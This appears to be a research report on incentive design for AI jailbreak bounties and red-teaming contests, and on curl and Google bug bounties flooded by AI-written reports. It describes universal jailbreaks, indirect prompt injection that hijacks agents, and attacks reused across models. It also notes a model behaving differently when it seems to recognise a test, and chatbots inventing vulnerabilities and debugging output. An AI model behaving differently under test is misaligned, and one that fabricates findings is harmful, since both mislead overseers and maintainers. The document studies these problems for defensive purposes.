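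All three accounts come from people who won money. Nobody has published what happened to those who had a report returned and gave up, or to the many participants who never filed one. Participants could also walk up to the judges' table, and volunteers helped them argue their case. McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without this help.

The organizers of a permanent online bounty would find it hard to offer the same feedback. Suppose it takes half an hour of a judge's time at $100 an hour, so each newcomer costs $50 to teach. If one in five goes on to file two valid reports, teaching adds $125 to the cost of each valid report. If only one in 50 does, it adds $1,250. The organizers of a permanent bounty would have longer to benefit from the people they teach, but online some of the feedback would go to people who paste it straight into a chatbot.

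### What the judges recommended

Some of the recommendations in *To Err is AI* would replace help at the table with better preparation. Participants would get a template listing what a report should include. They could also read a public list of successful reports, and perhaps unsuccessful ones, to learn what the judges want and what others have already found. Farley also asked for an example report.

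Honest newcomers learn from templates and examples, but these no longer filter out many bad reports. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), good writing is no longer a sign of careful work in reports of security holes, the same change that Galdin and Silbert found in job applications. A list of winning reports would also give chatbots something to imitate.

But the judges could check a report's data. The platform logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't run a hundred prompts, report the ten that failed and hide the rest. Spot checks of the logs showed that several participants had made arguments their own data contradicted. McGregor and colleagues say that a commercial programme should block such people, and recommend reputation scores like those Bugcrowd, the bounty platform they used, offers its paying clients.

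The logs don't rule out cherry-picking. OLMo and WildGuard are both public, so a participant could search for failures on a private copy and run only the prompts that caused them on the official platform. A judge could guard against this by writing 20 new prompts of the same type and checking whether the model fails on them at the rate the participant reported. This would also expose statistics invented by a chatbot.

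McGregor and colleagues think the most powerful addition would be a simple tool for participants to mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Without it, participants had to count by hand and describe the results in the text. Farley lost his last chance at a bounty because he ran out of time to count. The available automatic scoring confused people more than it helped.

They also advise developers to state a model's intended use, because otherwise nobody can show that the model violates it. The statement should cover the whole product, including filters like WildGuard. A developer that can't judge reports about a particular use, such as medical advice, should consider prohibiting that use. This advice is reasonable, but it gives developers a way to reduce the number of recorded flaws by promising less.

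### Reporting standards since 2024

The OLMo bounty tested a system that Cattell and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2024. The system adapts coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the software security practice of reporting a vulnerability privately and giving the company time to fix it before anyone publishes it. It adds fuller model cards, a way to bring common but unforeseen uses into scope, automated checking of reports and an independent panel for disputes. The panel matters because developers can use statistics to dismiss a real flaw, and participants can use them to present a chance result as a flaw. "Lying with statistics is possible on both sides," AI Village warned before the event, and it had experts ready to hear appeals.

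Most companies have done less than this. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 46 vendors, about one in six, clarified how people should report AI flaws.

AI Village found that the 2024 reports were hard for developers to use in bulk and that some of the tests behind the model card were faulty. For its third contest, it planned to pay people for finding errors in the tests, much as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam had done for the exam's answer key.

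The most concrete result so far is FLARE-AI, a reporting system that Longpre and colleagues, including McGregor and Avijit Ghosh, described in June 2026. Ghosh was one of the three people who proposed coordinated flaw disclosure. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Reporters first answer whether harm has already happened and whether someone could exploit the flaw on purpose, and then see only the relevant questions. They can send the finished report to many developers and databases at once.

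FLARE-AI makes reporting easier, as intended, but it has few defences against the problem the OLMo judges faced. Statistical evidence is optional, so a report can be complete with only a single bad answer. Contact details are also optional, which protects whistleblowers but makes it harder to give feedback or keep track of who sends worthless reports. If a worthless report goes to a dozen organisations, someone at each may have to read it. Security researchers consulted on the design worried that near-identical reports would flood the system, and suggested software to detect them.

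It is too early to know how serious this will be. Longpre and colleagues have tested the form with researchers but have not yet measured its effect on the number of reports or the speed of triage. When the demo opened on 1 July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) calls on developers to publish the rubrics they use to grade jailbreaks and to let independent experts hear appeals, both of which the OLMo bounty had. For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would grade reports, pass them to every affected company and pay rewards from a common fund. US government initiatives have also called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, according to Carnegie Mellon University,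 whose CERT Coordination Center has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988.

A clearinghouse would keep a dozen companies from each having to read the same bad report, but it would need enough staff to answer useful reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of dangerous requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

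## Red-teaming contests and jailbreak bounties for AI companies

If a program can check whether jailbreaks worked, people don't have to read most of them. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run public contests this way since September 2024 and pays mainly for the number of successful jailbreaks. OpenAI has tried a jury prize for the best reports, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have offered thousands of dollars for a single result that very few people can achieve.

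### Prizes for the number of breaks

Gray Swan ran its best-documented contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The main sponsor was the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed. Participants attacked 22 anonymized models, trying to get them to do 44 forbidden things in simulated jobs. Gray Swan calls a successful attack a "break". In one job, participants tried to make a model acting as a medical clerk reveal another patient's records.

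Participants in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* made 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). The prizes totaled $171,800, or about $2.80 per successful attempt. The contest's official rules divided the money five ways.

| Prize | Total | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | People with the most breaks, in single rounds or overall |
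| Shared pools | $45,000 | Everyone with a break, in proportion to their number |
| First breaks | $25,800 | $300 for the first person to break a given model on every target in a round |
| Needless refusals | $10,000 | $500 each for the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 new people to score a break |

The shared pools solved a problem that the judges of the OLMo bounty ran into when they paid $50 for every jailbreak. Each pool held $15,000, so additional breaks reduced the payment for each one without raising the total. With 3,000 breaks in a pool, each was worth $5. Only the first 15,000 breaks counted, so the payment couldn't fall below $1. People also had to earn at least $100 in total before Gray Swan paid them, but they could carry smaller sums over to later contests.

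The newcomer prize resembles the OLMo bounty's $50 tier, but each person could win it only once. Gray Swan also rewarded participation alone. A promotional post, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, advertised five Apple laptops and told people they could improve their chances by inviting friends. In a bounty with human judges, this could easily fill the queue with low-quality submissions, but here an uninformed friend's failed attempts used little more than computing power.

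### Reusing one attack

Each person could score only one break for each combination of model and target. Without this rule, someone with a working attack could have repeated it against the weakest model all month. The top five participants all finished with exactly 924 breaks, which is 21 models times 44 targets. They had probably broken nearly everything on offer, and speed decided their order. The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* from GSMA, the mobile industry association, has a better tie-break. It ranks tied participants by the share of their submissions that succeed.

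The rule did not stop people from using one attack on many targets. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) found groups of nearly identical attacks in the contest that worked on at least five targets and two models. One attack, with little changed except the request, worked on 58% of the targets tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. At that rate, it would break the model on about 25 of the 44 targets.

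It is useful to know how widely an attack works, but the sponsor doesn't need to pay people to find out. Once someone submits a new attack, the organisers can run it on the other models and targets themselves, as Zou and colleagues did after the contest. The organisers could then pay more for attacks that prove general and nothing for copies.

Another option is to pay for progress beyond what others have achieved. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) describes a $20,000 challenge, QSB, that sets aside $6,000 to be split equally among everyone who improves the best known result by at least 3%. The equal split limits the reward for repeated small improvements but gives people a reason to open several accounts.

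### How good the breaks were

A panel of AI models judged each submission, and participants who disagreed could appeal to experts at the UK institute. Appeals correct only wrongful rejections, because nobody appeals when a judge wrongly accepts their break. Zou and colleagues therefore checked the breaks with a stricter AI judge before turning them into a benchmark for testing other models.

They kept 4,700 attacks, or about 8% of the breaks. That percentage doesn't show how many breaks were valid, because a limit of five attacks for each combination of model and target capped the total at 4,840. They nearly reached that cap, which suggests that good attacks were plentiful. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, so the sponsors spent under $200,000 and got data that was useful beyond the models they had paid people to attack.

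The top ten of almost 2,000 participants made at least 14% of the successful attacks and won 31% of the prize money. Gray Swan paid 161 people in all.

A later, smaller contest was even more lopsided. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models for $40,000. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the breaks. The other 414 must therefore have succeeded about as often per attempt but tried much less.

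Participants in that contest could see a model's reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging, yet only 13% of the 67,634 submissions passed. A bounty with human judges would struggle at that rate, because the judges would have to read nearly eight submissions to find each valid one.

The number of breaks was also a poor measure of what people had found. The organisers removed exact copies but would have kept a copy with one character changed. The most general attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and it appeared in 63 nearly identical successful submissions, all from one person. It may well have been the contest's most important discovery, but it accounted for less than 1% of the breaks.

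Breaks of strong models were also more valuable, because the attacks were more likely to work on other models. The 44 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues took from breaks of Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks they took from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A contest that pays the same for both kinds of break encourages people to attack weak models, unless it limits how often they can be paid for breaking them.

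### The 2026 contests

Prizes have grown since then. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened a contest with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that attacks now take more technical skill because the targets are agents that browse and act, and that fewer people are able and willing to do the work. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, told Kahn that the company's community of about 15,000 would be shrinking if staff hadn't worked hard to keep people interested. Gray Swan has added permanent beginners' challenges and training certificates.

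Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the company's total payments at over $1 million across 19 contests. With the latest contest, from November 2026, it lists 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, of whom 1,179 made a successful attack. Nearly three quarters of the participants therefore never succeeded.

Those people may not have wasted anyone's time, but they can still distort the results. Contest organisers often compare models by the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose skilled attackers break a model on 6% of attempts and everyone else on 1%. The overall success rate is 3.5% if skilled attackers make half of the attempts, but 1.5% if they make a tenth. The model then looks more than twice as safe because unskilled people made more of the attempts. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest the effect was probably small, since the less active participants made few attempts and succeeded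 about as often as the rest. Organisers could avoid the problem by reporting rates for experienced attackers separately.

### OpenAI's jury prize on Kaggle

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download, and offered $500,000 for finding flaws in it. It ran the challenge on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. Weedon (2025) points out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI* that OpenAI asked for "novel" vulnerabilities. Participants could therefore choose what to look for. A program can't easily judge whether a flaw is new or important, and OpenAI used a jury of experts from its own staff and other laboratories.

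The rules limited how much the jury had to review. Each team of up to five people could enter once, and the ten best teams would each receive $50,000, according to the news site Turkmenportal. An entry could include up to five distinct findings, each with a reproducible report, according to an event listing titled *Red‑Teaming Challenge*.

More than 5,900 people took part in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge and the jury ranked over 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from MCML, a German research centre whose team did well. Even if every entry came from a team of five, nearly half of the participants submitted nothing. Some had probably only signed up to look around, but the work of documenting a flaw may have put others off.

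The cap on entries mattered more than the odds of winning. If all 600 entries had been equally good, each would have had a 1.7% chance of winning, worth about $830 on average. A team that spent an hour having a chatbot write a report, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, could still expect an average of $50. Without the cap, it would have had good reason to keep entering. If two jurors each spent an hour on every one of 600 entries, they would need 1,200 hours between them. The jurors were volunteers, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by a participant who writes as ndurner.

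The organisers don't appear to have published how many entries were valid, so we can't tell how well the cap worked. They did praise individual entries, and the jury called ndurner's work on how the model behaves when it seems to recognise a test "particularly interesting". The entry ndurner liked best came with code and a study of the model's internal activity that helped explain why the attack worked. The attack also worked on o4-mini. If the contest had paid for each successful attack, the entry's creators would have had no reason to write the explanation, which is probably the part that helps a developer most.

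Gray Swan has also tried jury prizes, on a much smaller scale. For a contest at DEF CON in 2025, it offered four $250 prizes for the attacks its judges found most interesting, and no prizes for speed.

### Bounties for a universal jailbreak

OpenAI's biology bounties pay for a very demanding result, a universal jailbreak, which is a single prompt that gets a model to answer every question in a set. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten questions about biological and chemical dangers with a single prompt, without triggering the company's moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts.

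OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions, limited the test to the Codex desktop app, and no longer listed a prize for using several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent and raised the reward to $50,000. It may also give smaller awards for partial success, at its discretion.

Participants have to apply, give their affiliation and experience, and sign a confidentiality agreement. This is partly to keep out poor submissions and partly because a successful entry contains dangerous answers, so OpenAI has good reason to care who is trying to get them.

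A prize for a single result gives people no reason to submit variations on a known trick, but it puts a lot of risk on the participant. Suppose an expert whose time is worth $100 an hour expects to need 80 hours. A $25,000 prize is worth trying for only if the expert has at least a 32% chance of winning. For a $50,000 prize, a 16% chance is enough. Someone who dislikes risk, or expects another participant to win first, would want better odds. OpenAI pays much more for the worst security flaws, up to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*), so an expert who can do both kinds of work may prefer to look for security flaws.

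In February 2025, Anthropic offered the public a similar prize for attacking its constitutional classifiers, programs that screen what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. In about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid these four $55,000 in total and the other 335 nothing, which averages about $15 for each hour that all participants spent.

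### What an unclaimed prize shows

Before that public test, Anthropic had offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an earlier version. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. The two versions aren't cleanly comparable, because the earlier one refused far more harmless requests. Still, the results of the public test a few months later would have surprised anyone who took the unclaimed prize as a sign that the approach was secure.

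How much an unclaimed prize shows depends on who tried to win it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a universal jailbreak that participants could find. If it has one, each person finds it with probability *q*, independently of the others. When *n* people have tried and failed, the probability that the jailbreak exists is

(1 − *q*)^*n* / (1 + (1 − *q*)^*n*)

| People who tried | Each one's chance of finding it | Chance that all fail if it exists | Chance that it exists after all fail |
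|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 59% | 37% |
| 20 | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 61% | 38% |

Five hundred uninformed people provide about as much evidence as five experts. A company that reports only how many people failed to break its safeguards can therefore make them sound much better tested than they are. The comparison also overstates the evidence from the larger group, because people often try the same ideas, and the fiftieth person to try one adds very little.

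OpenAI's biology bounties are even harder for outsiders to interpret. The confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. When OpenAI doubled the reward, it didn't mention whether anyone had won an earlier one. It might have raised the reward because nobody was succeeding, because too few good people were applying, or because a winner had convinced it that the bounty was worthwhile. OpenAI could publish the number of participants, their hours and the best partial score without revealing any attack, as Anthropic did with most of these figures.

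An unclaimed prize is also evidence only about the result that the rules describe. Suppose a prompt has a 60% chance of getting an answer to each question, independently of the others. It would get answers to five questions in a row 8% of the time and to ten in a row 0.6% of the time. Someone planning to cause harm might need only one answer and could keep trying, so a prompt that almost never wins the bounty could still be very dangerous. The GPT-5.5 prize also excluded jailbreaks that work only in the ordinary ChatGPT app.

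### Harm that someone can reproduce

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for flaws other than jailbreaks. The program also excludes other ways around OpenAI's content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as getting a model to use rude language or repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine (OpenAI, 2026).

The program covers attacks that take control of someone's AI agent through text the agent reads, but the attack must work at least half the time. Reports of other harmful actions by agents must show "plausible and material harm".

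The 50% rule is a good filter because an honest reporter with a reliable attack can run it ten times in a few minutes, and so can the staff who check it. An attack with a 70% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten runs, while one with a 20% success rate has only a 3% chance. The rule also filters out convincing chatbot-written reports of attacks that don't exist, because those attacks won't work when OpenAI runs them.

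But a less reliable attack can still do a lot of damage. If a criminal plants one where 10,000 agents will read it and it works on 5% of them, the criminal gains control of 500 agents. Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model, so requiring a 50% success rate would have excluded some of the breaks in their contest. OpenAI could accept less reliable attacks if the reporter gives a measured success rate and shows that the attack could reach many people. Checking these reports would take more runs, but a program can do them.

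OpenAI may also pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. Problems that build up over many conversations, such as a model gradually encouraging a user's false beliefs, may not qualify because they may have no single fix.

### Choosing the targets in advance

Gray Swan could handle millions of attempts because it had decided beforehand what counted as a break. That decision was also the main weakness of its contests, because participants couldn't earn money for finding harmful behaviours outside the 44 targets. The biology bounties are narrower still. The Kaggle challenge gave people the most freedom of these schemes to decide what to look for, and it needed a human jury and a strict limit on entries to keep the judging manageable.

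A developer that knows which harm it fears most, such as help with a biological weapon, should pay for a hard, narrow result, because a hundred reports of rude language won't show whether its safeguards against that harm work. If it wants to find what it has overlooked, it needs to ask a more open question and budget for people to read the answers. Once a jury in an open contest has accepted a new kind of flaw, the organisers can write a test for it and add it to the next automatically judged contest.

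Selecting people by their credentials can also exclude capable testers. Kahn reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. An application form that asks for affiliation and experience might screen out both.

Open contests let people without credentials show what they can do, with almost no extra work for the judges. Gray Swan invites its top performers to join paid testing work, and it runs private contests in which vetted people sometimes attack models that lack their usual safeguards. The top ten in the 2025 contest also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute. A company that runs a closed biology bounty could reserve some places for people with strong results in open contests, after the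 same background checks as everyone else. These contestants would still need help from a biologist to tell whether an answer was dangerous.

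## curl and Google: bug bounties under a flood of AI-written reports

OpenAI has published little about what its bounties bring in, but the project behind the file-transfer tool curl publishes almost everything. Perhaps 30 billion copies of curl run in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has counted the security reports it received under a bounty before chatbots could write a convincing report, under the same bounty afterwards, and after the project stopped offering rewards. None of the AI bounties described so far has a comparable record. The reports concern ordinary security holes rather than a model's behaviour, but the people who send them also weigh effort against reward, and someone has to check what they send.

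### From one in six to one in twenty

curl opened its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that runs such schemes for many organisations. A minor flaw earned roughly $500, a medium one $2,500 and a serious one almost $5,000, according to Stenberg, in *curl bug-bounty stats*. At the time of that count, people had sent 477 reports, about six a month, and 73 of them (15.4%) had described real vulnerabilities. By the end of the bounty, the total had reached 87 vulnerabilities, for more than $100,000 in rewards.

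In the bounty's later years, an outside fund called the Internet Bug Bounty paid all the rewards, and curl received a 20% share of the money for each flaw. The curl project still contributed its developers' time.

In 2025 the share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell below 5%. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts one of Stenberg's favourite examples, from May 2025. The reporter claimed to have found a new kind of attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, and included a demonstration and the output of a debugging session. The function named in the report did not exist, and the debugging session was made up. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

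Obvious AI slop, as he called such reports, made up only about 20% of submissions in the first half of 2025. He suspected that AI had misled many of the other reporters too, but that they hid it better. He also wondered whether the bounty's first five years had used up the flaws that were easy to find. In 2026, curl turned out to have plenty of flaws left, though many may have been too hard for most people to find before AI tools improved.

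Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up on rewards. He added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming put off some people, but not enough. He decided against charging a fee for each report. On 31 January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards. In its official notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith.

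### What it cost to find a real vulnerability

According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), three or four members of curl's seven-person security team checked each report, spending perhaps 30 minutes each and sometimes as long as three hours. Each report therefore took between 1.5 person-hours (three people for half an hour) and 12 person-hours (four people for three hours).

If 5% of reports are real, the team has to check an average of 20 to find one vulnerability, compared with about seven if 15% are real.

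| Share of reports that are real | Reports checked per vulnerability | Person-hours at 1.5 per report | Person-hours at 12 per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | 10 | 80 |
| 5% | 20 | 30 | 240 |

The average was probably nearer the low end, because three hours was the exception. But even the low end was a lot for this team. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, and a single bad report could use up all of it. Eight reports arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote the post.

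At $50 an hour, the low estimate of 30 person-hours of checking comes to $1,500, more than the average reward of $1,220 per vulnerability. When 15% of reports were real, the low estimate was $500.

Sending a chatbot-written report took almost no effort, so even a tiny chance of a reward could make it worthwhile. Stenberg had also said that many of the senders seemed to believe they were helping, and he warned that ending the rewards might not stop them.

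### Three changes in two months

On 4 February, with only four days of data since the bounty ended, Stenberg wrote that turning it off "may not make much difference". By 25 February, the flow had "dried out substantially" (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

He couldn't tell why, because curl had ended the rewards and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code, at the same time. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team wanted, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March. The project did not bring back the rewards, and in its official notice it also ruled out helping researchers get paid by anyone else for finding flaws in curl.

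| Period | Reward | Where people sent reports | What came in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decline | Yes | HackerOne | About six a month, 15% real |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | More than double the earlier rate, under 5% real |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Far fewer reports |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate, 15–16% real |

The last row comes from a 22 April post in which Stenberg announced that slop was no longer a problem. Report volume was higher than ever and almost every report involved AI, but the share that identified real vulnerabilities had returned to its level before the decline.

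February may have been quiet because of the change of platform. Stenberg suspected that the people who sent slop hadn't yet found the new one. But the change can't explain why the reports were so much better in April, when they were going to the same platform that had received the slop.

Better AI tools are a stronger explanation for the improvement. When someone on social media asked what curl had done to raise the quality, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In an informal poll, people from at least 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, and those projects can't all have just dropped a bounty.

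The role of the reward is harder to judge. HackerOne had compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, over the four quarters before curl's bounty program closed. The number of reports to curl rose sharply, while the numbers for the other projects stayed mostly flat or fell slightly. All of these projects offered money, and everyone had the same chatbots, so those two things weren't enough to cause a flood. A reward wasn't necessary to cause a flood either. At Stenberg's FOSDEM talk, an audience member said that reports to their project had risen by 600%, although it had never had a bounty.

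Nobody knows what made curl different in 2025. Its fame probably contributed. It is also written in C, which makes it easy to write past the end of a block of memory, and six of the 21 reports on Stenberg's public list of slop alleged that mistake. A chatbot asked to find a security hole in a C program will readily suggest one. But Ruby and Node also contain a lot of C and C++, so this is at best part of the explanation. By April 2026, Ruby was among the projects that reported a surge.

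There is still some reason to think that removing the money helped. Submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports". People reporting to Bugcrowd and Nextcloud had access to the same improved tools as those reporting to curl. If the tools alone had improved curl's reports, paid programmes should have received better reports that spring too.

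The comparison is rough because many of Bugcrowd's clients keep their source code secret, which leaves a model with less information for checking suspected bugs. Nextcloud is an exception because its code is public, but it is only one case.

The most likely explanation is that better tools made careful reporters much more productive, and the lack of a reward kept away many careless ones. curl could test the effect of removing rewards by paying them again for a few months, though this might bring another flood of low-quality reports. It would also need a new sponsor because, according to SecurityWeek, the Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new reports in the spring after an influx of AI-assisted research.

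### Publicity as a reward

Finding a flaw in curl still has benefits now that the bounty has ended. Each confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE, a number in a public catalogue of security flaws, and being credited with one is good advertising for the finder.

AISLE, a company that sells AI security software, has used its curl reports for publicity. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that scans of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model and OpenAI's Codex Security were finding nothing more. AISLE ran its own system and had sent 29 reports by the next day. Six became CVEs, which the company announced under a headline that named both rivals (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). In the entry condition, *b* was still well above zero for AISLE. But because the reports carried the company's name, sending bad ones would have hurt its reputation, a risk that anonymous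 bounty hunters don't face.

Reports were already arriving at double the 2025 rate a month before Stenberg's blog post of 11 May, in which he said that Mythos had found just one vulnerability in curl. His post may well have encouraged more reports, but the timing contradicts the claim in an earlier AISLE post (2026) that it started the whole wave.

### A year of accurate reports

The good reports soon became a burden too. By late May, curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how Stenberg spent almost all his days on them. He had to verify each claim and judge how serious it was. If it held up, he also had to write a fix, work out when the mistake had entered the code, and write a public advisory. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

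The team responded by refusing all vulnerability reports in July. One person emailed Stenberg a report anyway, and he ignored it. The developers went back to writing features and answering ordinary requests, and Stenberg said the break was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no harm to users, but said in early August that it was too soon to be sure.

The workload rose again in October. A release on the 14th fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including one found by Anthropic that was the first since 2023 that curl had rated as high severity. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week* for 24 October, about ten new reports arrived each day over the following weekend and the days after it. Even at 1.5 person-hours each, checking them would take 15 hours a day, or two people's full-time work.

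Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor and moderate vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, and only serious ones privately. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that the new policy gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these vulnerabilities. He doesn't expect the policy to reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share that work.

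By 21 November 2026, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, more than in any previous year. Volunteers were picking up reported problems and submitting fixes, and many used AI to do so. Stenberg now has to spend more time reviewing their code, and curl has limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

### Forty-five findings in one email

At the end of October, curl joined a free scheme in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects for security holes. On 5 November, curl received a single automated email that listed 45 vulnerabilities. The team's verdicts appear in Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

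| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| A bug, but not a security problem | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last one had the matter backwards. Its suggested patch would have created the very vulnerability that the finding warned about.

Of the 45 problems the scanner flagged, 41 (91%) were real faults, but only 11% of the 45 were vulnerabilities. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of vulnerability reports to curl were ordinary bugs. If the share confirmed as vulnerabilities stayed near 15%, roughly 58% of those reports described something that needed fixing. The scanner was therefore more accurate than the average reporter about whether the code was faulty, but less accurate about whether the fault mattered for security. The comparison is a little unfair to the scanner because curl had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities.

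curl had asked for the scan, Anthropic earned no reward, and most of the findings were true, so neither ignorance nor greed explains this batch. The findings still took the team days to sort, and 11 of the problems were unfixed two weeks later. Stenberg wrote that if future findings were as trivial, curl might reconsider taking part. *Daniel's week* for 5 December records that another 25 arrived that week, all rated low, and that the team put them off until after its next release. That release was already due to include 19 CVEs.

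By mid-November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as its bounty had brought in over almost seven years. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 2026 total includes flaws curl learned about by any route, and most of the recent ones are minor. But almost all of the 81 came after the rewards had ended, so curl didn't need a bounty to learn about its flaws in 2026. The bounty had been a way to get skilled people to spend days reading code, and by 2026 a model could do much of that reading for a few dollars.

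### Google closes part of its bounty

Google has far more money and staff than curl, but it also had trouble keeping up with reports. Since 2022 it has paid outsiders for finding flaws in the open-source software it publishes, such as the programming language Go. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the software itself. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google as attributing the decision to a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not ...". Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

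The pause is narrower than some headlines suggested. Google still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning the systems that build and deliver its code, and some flaws may qualify for its separate cloud bounty. Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

Google first tried stricter rules. In March 2026 it began requiring better proof for some reports, such as a reproduction of the flaw in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service (CSO Online, 2026, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*). It also stopped paying for some vulnerabilities in its less important projects. Six months later it closed this part of the bounty, so the new rules were evidently not enough.

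Google paid for reports and got mostly invalid ones, while curl paid nothing and, in the same months, got mostly accurate ones. This may suggest that money attracts bad reports, but Google has not published how many reports it received or what share was valid, and "not valid" may include more than false reports. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that some reports in the surge Google described in March explained vulnerabilities that the model had hallucinated, while others pointed out real coding mistakes that no attacker could reach or that hardly mattered.

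curl would call the second kind "just a bug". Around 85% of the reports it received in April were not confirmed vulnerabilities, so by a strict standard the vast majority of those were invalid too. Google's inbox may have been full of nonsense, or it may have looked more like curl's than the company's statement implies. GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, says that Google is "completely overwhelmed" by real vulnerabilities that AI models have found, both inside and outside the company. That is an outsider's view and concerns Android more than the open-source bounty, but it fits what happened at curl.

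### Too many false reports and too many true ones

A high valid share doesn't mean that a team can cope. Let *n* be the number of reports a month, *t* the hours it takes to check one, *v* the share that are real vulnerabilities, and *f* the further hours of work that each real one requires. The total is

*n*·(*t* + *v*·*f*)

The table's report counts and valid shares are rounded from Stenberg's figures. The times are invented: three person-hours to check a report and another eight to fix and announce a real vulnerability.

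| Period | Reports a month | Real | Checking hours per vulnerability | Total hours a month | Total if only the real ones arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decline | 6 | 15% | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| 2025 | 15 | 5% | 60 | 51 | 8 |
| Spring 2026 | 30 | 15% | 20 | 126 | 50 |

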